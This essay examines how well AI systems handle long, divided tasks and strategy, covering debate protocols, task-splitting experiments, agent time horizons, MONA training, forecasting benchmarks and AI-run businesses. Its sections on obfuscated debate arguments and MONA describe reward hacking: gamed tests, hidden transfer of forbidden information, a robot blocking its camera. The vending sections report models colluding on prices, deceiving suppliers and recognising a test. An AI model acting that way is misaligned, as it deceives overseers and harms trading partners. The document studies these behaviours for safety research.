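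An example separates the two causes. Suppose a manager would gain $200 if an engineer worked late, and the evening is worth $180 to the engineer. If the manager wrongly guesses that it is worth $300, they may never ask the engineer to stay, even if both want what is best for the team, because sharing a goal does not give the manager the correct figure. If the engineer also wants personal gain and demands $250, the deal fails for a second reason, which a shared goal would remove.

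The experiments suggest that removing conflicts of interest would not be enough, because information also has to reach someone who knows that it matters and has time to use it. Players in the relay had nothing to gain by misleading the next player, but most still made little progress. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment did not have to communicate with anyone, since each had both choices and all the information, but most still failed to combine the two choices.

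Adding more workers may also create a problem. Suppose that one in every thousand of the 10,000 helpers at the bottom returns a wrong but alarming answer, believing it to be urgent. The level above then receives about ten such answers among thousands of dull, correct ones. If people pass on whatever sounds most compelling, persuasive errors can reach the top without anyone intending to deceive.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

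Deliberate deception makes this worse. In the debate approach to AI safety, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. A long argument may be too much for the judge to check, but the opponent can point to its weakest step, so the judge needs to examine only that step. The approach therefore relies on the honest debater finding the flaw.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that debate can fail, after experiments in which people played the debaters. In what they called the obfuscated-arguments problem, a dishonest debater presents a long argument in which every step looks acceptable. The opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't say where the mistake is.

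For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that it isn't prime without revealing either factor, and there is no known fast way for computers to find the factors. A dishonest debater, who doesn't need to know the factors, says that the number is prime because no whole number between 1 and its square root divides it. The debater then splits this claim in two: nothing in the lower half of the range divides it, and nothing in the upper half does. The opponent knows that one of these statements is false but has to guess which, and the debater then splits the half the opponent picks. Because the square root has 300 digits, it takes about 1,000 halvings to reach a single number, and one wrong guess leaves the opponent attacking a true statement.

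Here the judge could run the quick test. The danger arises when the honest debater has good reasons that the judge can't follow, so the judge has to rely on the step-by-step argument. Ought's method of judging claims about films would be vulnerable too. If an argument has 100 steps and judges think each is 99% likely to be sound, they will pass every step, even though the chance that all are sound is only 37% if errors are independent.

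Prover-estimator debate, a proposal from 2025, builds on this arithmetic. One AI system, the prover, breaks its argument into steps. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each step is true, not find the flaw. Those probabilities limit how credible the conclusion can be. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues about that step.

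Suppose that one of the 100 steps is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each step a 99% probability of being true, which gives the conclusion a probability of 37%. To raise that figure, the prover has to show that some estimate is too low. But a step the prover picks at random is true 99% of the time, as the estimator said, so the prover gains nothing on average by challenging it. The dishonest side is now also at a disadvantage when neither system can locate the flaw.

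The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The estimator must have computing power comparable to the prover's, since a prover who could locate the flaw could also choose which steps to challenge. People must be able to judge the smallest steps correctly, and training must produce systems that play the debate well. The honest prover also needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its steps shift slightly. An honest argument with 100 true and necessary steps is unstable, because an estimator who gives each step a 99% probability leaves the conclusion at 37%, and a gap of one percentage point on a single step may be too small to settle. Three independent arguments, each sufficient alone, are much more stable. If each has a 90% chance of being right, the conclusion is 99.9% likely, and lowering each chance to 89% hardly changes that.

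Many strategic plans are closer to the chain of 100 steps. A company's ten-year strategy may work only if the product, the financing and the timing all succeed. Barak and Edelman doubted that a sensible board would follow such a plan. If every argument for the plan is equally fragile, prover-estimator debate does not guarantee that an honest adviser could convince the board, even when the plan is good.

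## Experiments with AI systems that split tasks

A system can be reliable over a long chain of steps if it can do each step several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), using the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, language models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six discs and almost always failed with more.

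### A million moves without a mistake

The MAKER system sends a separate request to a language model for every move. The request contains the rules, a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next request. Even half a million moves in, the model doesn't have to read through the earlier ones, whereas the players in Ought's programming relay spent much of their ten minutes catching up on previous players' work.

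For each move, MAKER follows these steps:

1. It asks the model for the next move at least three times.
2. It discards any answer that has the wrong format or runs to more than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
3. It keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other.
4. It makes that move and goes on to the next.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and that in the worst case all the wrong votes agree with each other. The answer that first gets k votes ahead is then right with probability

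1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The table shows what this means for a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

A lead of three usually takes only three votes, so near-certainty requires about three times as many model calls as making each move once. A puzzle with a billion moves would need a lead of four. MAKER ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and made every move correctly.

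The voting works because the steps are short. If each worker had to make 10,000 moves, only about one attempt in 22,000 would get every move right, so a vote would almost never include two correct answers.

Voting also works only if the model rarely repeats the same mistake. In two separate runs over the same 10,000 positions, Meyerson and colleagues found no position where the model was wrong both times. A few positions were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long or badly formatted answers helped mainly by removing mistakes that tended to recur. If the model had preferred a wrong move by 60% to 40% at even one position, voting until one move led by three votes would have chosen the wrong move there 77% of the time.

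The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The recipe was already known, and every request included it. The position of the discs is a complete interface, since nothing else about the past affects the next move. Each position also has one right answer under the recipe, so a simple program can count the votes. The aim was to find out how reliably language models can carry out instructions, though a few lines of ordinary code would solve the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this finely. In an early test on multiplying large numbers, they also had AI workers propose the divisions and vote on them, with promising results.

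A price war has no known step-by-step solution, and part of its current state is what the rival is thinking. Voting could even do harm when the best strategy is to choose at random. If a team of workers voted on which bridge the fugitive should cross, the vote would favour the bridge they were most likely to pick, and the pursuer could exploit that pattern.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) addresses whether the standard equations of fluid flow, starting from smooth motion, can ever produce infinite speeds. Nobody knew a method for solving this problem. AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act over many steps, proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds.

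OpenAI's researchers split the task at the top level by giving different groups of agents different versions of the problem. In two versions, the agents had to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and in two others, that it can break down. A proof from any one group was enough, so nobody had to combine the groups' answers.

But the researchers also shared work between the groups. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, about a fluid without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and turning it into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

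OpenAI doesn't describe how the 10,000 agents divided the work. They could message each other freely, and those working on this problem sent 2.7 million messages. MAKER's workers, by contrast, communicate only by passing on a position. The proof therefore shows that a very large group can solve a hard problem together, but it is weak evidence that the problem could be split into cleanly separate parts. It is also unclear how much the number of agents mattered, since OpenAI reports no attempt by a small team with the same total computing power.

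Software is easier to divide in this way. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 other agents for eight days and produced a working operating system that starts up on a laptop and has its own disk, keyboard and network drivers. However, designers settled long ago where most of the boundaries between the parts of an operating system should go.

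### When more agents get in the way

A single success can't show whether a team did better than one agent would have. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) made that comparison directly, with 260 combinations of model, task and design. It kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same across five designs:

- **Single agent:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work without communicating, and the system combines their answers.
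- **Centralised:** a coordinator hands out the work and collects the results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss the task with each other.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs agents who can also talk to each other.

The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, several agents can look into a company's revenue, costs and competitors at the same time, and the centralised design scored about 81% higher than a single agent. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, each action uses up materials, which changes what the player can do next. Every team design did worse than a single agent on this task, by between 39% and 70%.

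Part of the reason is that messages use computation from a fixed budget. An agent that has to explain its half-finished plan to four others has less computation left for planning. A team with a larger budget might therefore beat a single agent on some tasks where it lost here. But the study shows that adding agents doesn't automatically improve results, and that the same team can do much better or much worse than one agent depending on how a task's steps are connected.

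*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications. The title refers to a classic book on software projects, which argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. As the team grew, token use per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. Total token use kept rising. Token use doesn't measure quality, so this result doesn't mean that eight agents produce the best applications. The ideal number must also vary greatly between tasks, since OpenAI's winning group was more than a thousand times as large.

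### Half-lives

Even a single agent has trouble with long tasks. METR measures this by timing skilled people on a set of software tasks and giving the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's "time horizon" is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. Suppose that a long task is a chain of small ones, that failing any of them ruins the whole, and that the risk of failure is the same for every minute a person would need. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

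2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of two hours completes a quarter of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour tasks. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to stick to tasks that take a person less than two minutes.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models in more than 10,000 runs on tasks whose length its programs could adjust. Assuming a constant risk of failure at each step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, the success rate mostly stayed close to perfect up to some critical length and then collapsed. An agent that passes a test at the usual length may therefore fail badly on a task only twenty steps longer.

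Other data fit a constant risk less well. If the risk were constant, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. So agents did worse on short tasks than their half-lives implied.

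OpenAI's agents do better on long research tasks than their results on shorter ones would suggest. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If doubling the length meant taking the same risk twice, the second figure should have been about 21% (0.46 × 0.46).

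One explanation is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that gets through the early steps has understood the problem. Ord later adopted this view. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success rates can't establish it, because a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. In the table, half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour.

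| Task length | Single half-life of 2 hours | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average of easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 84% | 25% | 55% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 71% | 6% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |

The risk is constant within each task, but the average in the last column falls much more slowly than the single half-life predicts. Almost all the eight-hour tasks the agent completes are easy.

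Running the same task twice can help distinguish these explanations. If the risk fell during a task, an agent would be less likely to fail in the second hour of a two-hour task than in the first, so it would complete two-hour tasks more often than it completed a one-hour task twice in a row. Zhao found the reverse for the five most advanced models in the first version of METR's tests. This is evidence against a falling risk, provided that repeated runs are independent and the time a human takes is a fair measure of a task's length. In the second version, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

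Repeated runs also suggest that many failures aren't due to chance. When an agent attempted the same METR task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Some tasks probably contain one step that the agent can't do, comparable to the few variables that determined everything else in the delivery-planning problem. Neither voting nor making the other steps more reliable would get the agent past such a step.

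### Longer tasks and messier ones

In the 2025 paper, METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), three hours for GPT-5, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026). *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

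The latest figures are rough, because the best models now complete most of METR's tasks. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is 5 to 66 hours. The human times are uncertain too, since some come from very few attempts and others are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The trend is therefore much better established than any particular horizon.

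Equal steps along the trend may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The kind of task matters as well as its length. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness". For example, a task is messier if some mistakes can't be undone, if the situation changes while the agent is working, or if the agent has to seek out information that nobody has mentioned. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of similar length, but improved at about the same rate on both.

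That is some evidence against a sharp divide between tidy tasks and the rest of life, but the tasks covered only the lower half of the scale. They averaged about 3 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at work that called for judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

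One reason may be how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer immediately, as it often can in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Barak and Edelman similarly distinguished between short-term and long-term goals.

METR's original tasks involved no other agents, which is their main limitation for strategic situations. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of this and other differences from real tasks: a computer could score every task, and few punished a single mistake or required the agent to use a scarce resource sparingly. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the graph. That goes too far for software, where a tenfold increase in horizon is clearly meaningful, but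 the graph can't show whether an agent that works alone for 16 hours could outwit a competitor even briefly.

### Work that arrives undivided

Someone had already separated METR's original tasks from a larger project and decided what would count as success. Real jobs rarely start that way. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to include this preparation by giving models its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context and choose their tools themselves (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two leading models met 65% of the grading criteria on average.

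In November 2026, Hong reported results for six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

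An average of 82% is less impressive if the criteria depend on each other. A research plan can have a clear title, a sensible budget and a good reading list, and still be worthless because it asks the wrong question. An editor could fix a bad reading list in an hour, but fixing the question would mean starting again. Most of the weaknesses Hong describes are similarly hard to repair, because choosing what matters affects all the later work.

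The test covers one small organisation, whose staff also did the grading, so other employers might get different results. But OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, where they mainly have to notice when something goes wrong, but only 35% of tasks that involved launching the runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

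People may need to divide less of the work themselves as models improve. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned the work itself when it built the operating system. But different engineers would have understood the request it was given in the same way, and it could check whether each part worked. Epoch's tasks are a better guide for a company that wants "a strategy for the next five years", because the company first has to find out what the sub-problems are.

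### Training one step at a time

Developers can also divide a task while they train an AI system. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system gets credit for an early step according to everything that follows from it. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for successive steps, training favours whatever makes

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

as large as possible. The system can therefore learn to prepare a trick in one step and collect the reward several steps later. An overseer who looks at each step may see nothing wrong.

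Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to prevent this. MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". It trains each step to maximise only

r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later on. The overseer tries to look ahead, but the system gains nothing from what actually happens afterwards, so it has no reason to set up a trick for a later step. Unlike potential-based bonuses, MONA deliberately changes which plan is best.

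Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

- **Programming:** A language model writes tests for a piece of software and then writes code that has to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and the code got worse. With MONA, the overseer judged the tests on their quality, and the model kept writing useful ones.
- **Loan applications:** A language model reviews an application and then decides whether to approve it. It can score higher by using the applicant's nationality, which it is not supposed to do. Ordinary training encouraged it to pass this information from one step to the next in a hidden form, and MONA prevented that.
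- **A grid of squares:** A simulated robot gets a reward for each box it pushes into a hole, but its designers want only one box there. A camera ends the task once it sees a box go in. With ordinary training, the robot learned to block the camera with one box and then push in the others. With MONA, it pushed in a single box and stopped.

In each case, MONA avoided the trick without anyone having to detect it. The settings were small and artificial, and their designers built a tempting trick into each one. The experiments show that the method can work as intended, but not how often such tricks arise in ordinary training or how much useful performance a large project would lose by using MONA.

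How much performance is lost by using MONA depends on what the overseer can foresee. Suppose the drill maker, whose new battery pays off only with a new plant, uses MONA to train an AI system that decides on the battery and then on the plant. An overseer who expects the plant to follow will rate the new battery highly, and the firm will end up with both. An overseer who hasn't thought of the plant will see only a loss of $3 million, so the system will learn to keep the old battery.

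Ordinary training could find the better plan by trying all four combinations, even if nobody understood it beforehand. But it would be just as likely to find that faking the sales figures earns an even higher reward. MONA rules out both discoveries, because it has no way to separate a brilliant plan that the overseer doesn't understand from a harmful one. A company would lose very little by training its systems this way if Barak and Edelman are right that inscrutable long-term strategies have little value outside games like chess. But it could lose a great deal to a competitor that risks ordinary training if the best strategies usually involve a step that looks bad until the rest is in place.

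Developers can reduce the loss by making each step larger. If the system proposes the battery and the plant together, the overseer can see what the pair would earn. But the overseer then has to judge a bigger plan, and the system can more easily hide a trick within a single step, which MONA doesn't protect against.

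## Observation: forecasting, leadership and businesses run by AI

Laboratory experiments need tasks that somebody can score within hours or days. But firms and governments make many decisions whose results take years to appear, and they rarely find out what the alternative would have achieved. Outside the laboratory, forecasting has the best records, because the answer to each question eventually becomes known.

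### How far ahead forecasts reach

Weather forecasts are useful for about ten days. Political forecasts stay useful for longer, but in Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years ahead. Market prices are hard to predict for a different reason. People who find a pattern in them trade on it until it disappears. AI Impacts thinks this probably describes markets better than chaos does. A stronger forecaster could profit from a new pattern, but only until others noticed it.

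Researchers often grade forecasts by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two forecasters answer questions for which yes and no are equally likely. Each relies on a source, knows how often that source is wrong, and gives probabilities that match its error rate. The table shows their average scores if the sources get less accurate with distance.

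| Horizon | Better source is right | Weaker source is right | Brier scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 90% | 80% | 0.090 and 0.160 | 0.070 |
| One year | 60% | 57% | 0.240 and 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Ten years | 50% | 50% | 0.250 and 0.250 | 0 |

If the diminishing-returns argument is right, AI systems should show this pattern when they compete with people. The pattern would be hard to confirm, because detecting a gap of 0.005 takes far more questions than detecting a gap of 0.07, and each question takes a year to resolve.

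### AI systems against superforecasters

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics. Others come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and often require judgement about one-off events.

Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points. The models had improved by 0.015 points in a year, and the paper projected that they would catch up in November 2026. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that a specialised system had already matched superforecasters by November 2025.

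By July 2026, entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the platform questions. In April, the superforecasters had led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

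Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information about them and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final probability, so it has much more information than a list of numbers would provide. The results don't show how much the splitting helps.

The human data in the comparison are out of date. ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed measurement of humans. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

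Other comparisons have been less favourable to AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly contests in which professional forecasters outscored the bots, by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20 in the second quarter of 2025. In July 2026, Scott Alexander estimated in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best AI systems were still slightly behind the top professionals and would catch up in about six months. Some of those professionals were no longer confident they could win.

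On the whole, the best AI systems seem to forecast about as well as very good human forecasters, and possibly a little worse than the very best. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast political events much better than trained people, and so far they have been right.

Copying the market price is a simpler standard that is harder to beat. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for a platform question, so any of them could copy it. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. Either market prices are already close to the best possible forecasts, or today's forecasters, both human and AI, all miss much the same things.

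None of this shows whether AI systems do relatively worse at long horizons. A new system joins ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, so its first ranking covers only what it predicted up to 50 days ahead. The preliminary leaderboard, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, usually lists a system after about ten days. The AI systems' best results therefore come from horizons short enough that even Barak and Edelman would expect skill to help.

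### Test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman also use data about people to support their view that intelligence matters less in long-term jobs. Dal Bó and colleagues compared how Swedish men in various occupations had scored on the army's entrance tests. The table gives some of the figures as they appear in *AI will change the world but won't take it over*. The average score is about 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.

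| Occupation | Average score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Doctors score higher than the leaders of companies, cities and the country, but most of those leaders earn more. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that leadership depends less on cognitive ability.

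The chief executives' scores don't fit that interpretation well. Running a large firm requires coordinating more people, and probably planning further ahead, than running a small one. If that made intelligence less useful, large firms would have no particular reason to choose cleverer leaders, yet the average score rises from 5.8 to 6.7 with the size of the firm.

Selection for other traits could also produce the gap between doctors and executives. If a profession admitted everyone in the top 28% on the test and ignored everything else, its members would average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, as the doctors do. If boards instead chose executives from the top 1% of men on the sum of nine unrelated traits, one of which was intelligence, those executives would average only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, close to the actual figure for heads of large firms. They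 would score lower than the doctors even though the boards were far more selective and higher intelligence always improved a candidate's chances.

AI Impacts points out that a trade-off between intelligence and something like charisma would also explain the data, and an AI system need not face the same trade-off. The Swedish figures show how intelligent the people in a job are. They don't measure how much better the job goes when a more intelligent person does it, which is the marginal benefit that AI Impacts expects chaos to reduce. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to compare similar firms whose leaders had different scores.

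The pay gap is also ambiguous. High salaries ought to attract people who could otherwise become doctors, so boards may be looking for something other than intelligence. But small improvements in decisions at the top of a large firm are worth a lot. If better decisions raise a profit of one billion kronor by 1%, the firm gains ten million, about five times the average pay in the table for running such a firm.

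Even a perfect study of Swedish men would cover a narrow range of ability, since the averages in the table differ by at most 0.8 standard deviations. Similarly, comparing club chess players with slightly different ratings could not have shown anyone how strongly Stockfish would play.

Barak and Edelman add that many leaders succeed in one setting and then fail in another that looks similar. Luck may explain much of this, or success may depend on details people overlook, in which case a better optimiser could outperform them.

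### A battery company in a simulator

A simulation allows a fairer comparison because every player can run the same company. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 language models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy.

The player manages a battery manufacturer for eight years. An established technology brings in about 80% of revenue at first, and a new one brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget, which cannot exceed 3% of forecast revenue. Around the fourth year, the old batteries start to face cheap foreign competition. The new batteries need several years of research before they sell well, but sales may then grow very quickly.

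Sales of the old batteries pay for research on the new ones, so a player who switches too early runs out of money. But a player has to switch eventually, or there will be nothing to replace the old batteries when they decline. The simulation also "fires" managers who miss their sales forecasts too badly or lose money three years in a row.

Allen and McDonald changed all the names in the simulation and rewrote its introduction, because the models might have read published advice on how to win. When they asked six models about the original simulation, four could describe it in detail. None had useful advice about the renamed version.

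The score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. As a rough human standard, Allen and McDonald used the first attempts of 249 MBA students, who made an average total profit of $62 million. Models from 2022 and 2023 scored well below the students. A small reasoning model from early 2025, o3-mini, scored highest overall. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini also beat the student average.

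More advanced models then did worse. GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below the student average, although they were better at most other things. The pattern was clearest in GPT-5, which made good profits from the old batteries but invested little in the new ones. In one run, it proposed pausing all research on the new technology because of the long lead times.

Part of this may be a disagreement about the goal. The instructions didn't specify what to maximise, and a manager who cared only about eight years of profit could reasonably neglect the new batteries. Among the students, total profit was almost unrelated to final revenue from the new technology.

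Allen and McDonald therefore repeated the test with instructions that stressed the new technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly. o3-mini did much worse than when it had to find the balance itself, because it spent so heavily on the new batteries that it ruined the old business and lost its job.

This is good evidence that general ability doesn't guarantee a sensible balance between the parts of a business. It is weaker evidence about competition, because the rivals are simulated and don't respond to the player as people would. The students also worked at home while taking a course that covered this kind of problem, and some may have used AI. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so current ones might do much better.

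### A vending machine for a year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an AI agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The agent finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. The best models kept working at a steady rate all year and found goods at low prices. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much. The estimate isn't based on people playing, but if it is right, models still have a lot of room to improve even at running a simple business.

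Claude Fable 5.2 did best in Hong's test of real office work but ranked only 12th here, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It haggled weakly, and its orders were too small for wholesale prices. The drill firm missed its supplier's discount in the same way.

Fable 5.2 also identified the task as a test and recalled details from a paper about that test. When a supplier failed or a customer complained, it treated this as a possible trick. The result may therefore be weak evidence of how it would run a real machine.

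Andon Labs also has models run competing machines at the same location. The table gives average final balances from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Alone | Against the other two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, so skill at running a machine alone carried over to competition. But all three models made less money than they had alone, and Grok lost its lead over Opus, though with so few games that could be chance.

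Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in an earlier contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. In the September tests, the models didn't collude, but all of them deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it hadn't paid for. A real supplier might sue or refuse further orders, and some of that cost would come after the year that counts towards the agent's score.

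### Shops with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the model had to manage stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the model lost money and that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

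In a second phase, the business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reports that weeks with losses largely disappeared. Newer models probably helped, but the agent also got better tools, including software for keeping customer records. Anthropic kept changing the set-up, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, and hired and scheduled human staff. After five months, the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 of its $100,000 budget left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

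Some of Luna's mistakes concerned a single part of the business. For instance, it charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. Anyone who looked up the usual price could correct that without knowing anything else about the shop.

Other mistakes came from failing to connect the parts. Luna wrote an attendance policy and later lost track of it. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna recommended dismissal, and it did so only after Andon Labs prompted it to look for its own policies. A friendly reply to a late employee is reasonable by itself, but it is a mistake when the employee has been late 16 times before and the shop has a rule about it.

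Andon Labs' co-founder Axel Backlund made a similar distinction. Luna could do all the tasks "individually", Backlund said in remarks quoted in *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, but perhaps lacked a strategic element needed to make a profit. The same division shows up in the simulations:

| Business | Mistake in one part | Mistake in fitting the parts together |
|---|---|---|
| Back Bay Battery | Bad sales forecasts | Protecting current profit by starving the new technology |
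| Vending-Bench 2 | Weak haggling | Ordering too little to get wholesale prices |
| Andon Market | Overpriced books | Forgetting the attendance policy when staff were late |

The second kind is harder to notice, because each decision can look sensible on its own. But the table doesn't show which kind cost more. Better haggling alone might be worth thousands of dollars a year in Vending-Bench, and nobody has calculated what Luna's forgotten policy cost.

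### Compared with what?

Luna's losses don't show that a person would have done better. Andon Labs signed the lease, at $7,500 a month. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, nearly twice what the shop took in, and the AI cost about another $20,000. An experienced shopkeeper probably wouldn't have had the AI fees, but might still have lost money there.

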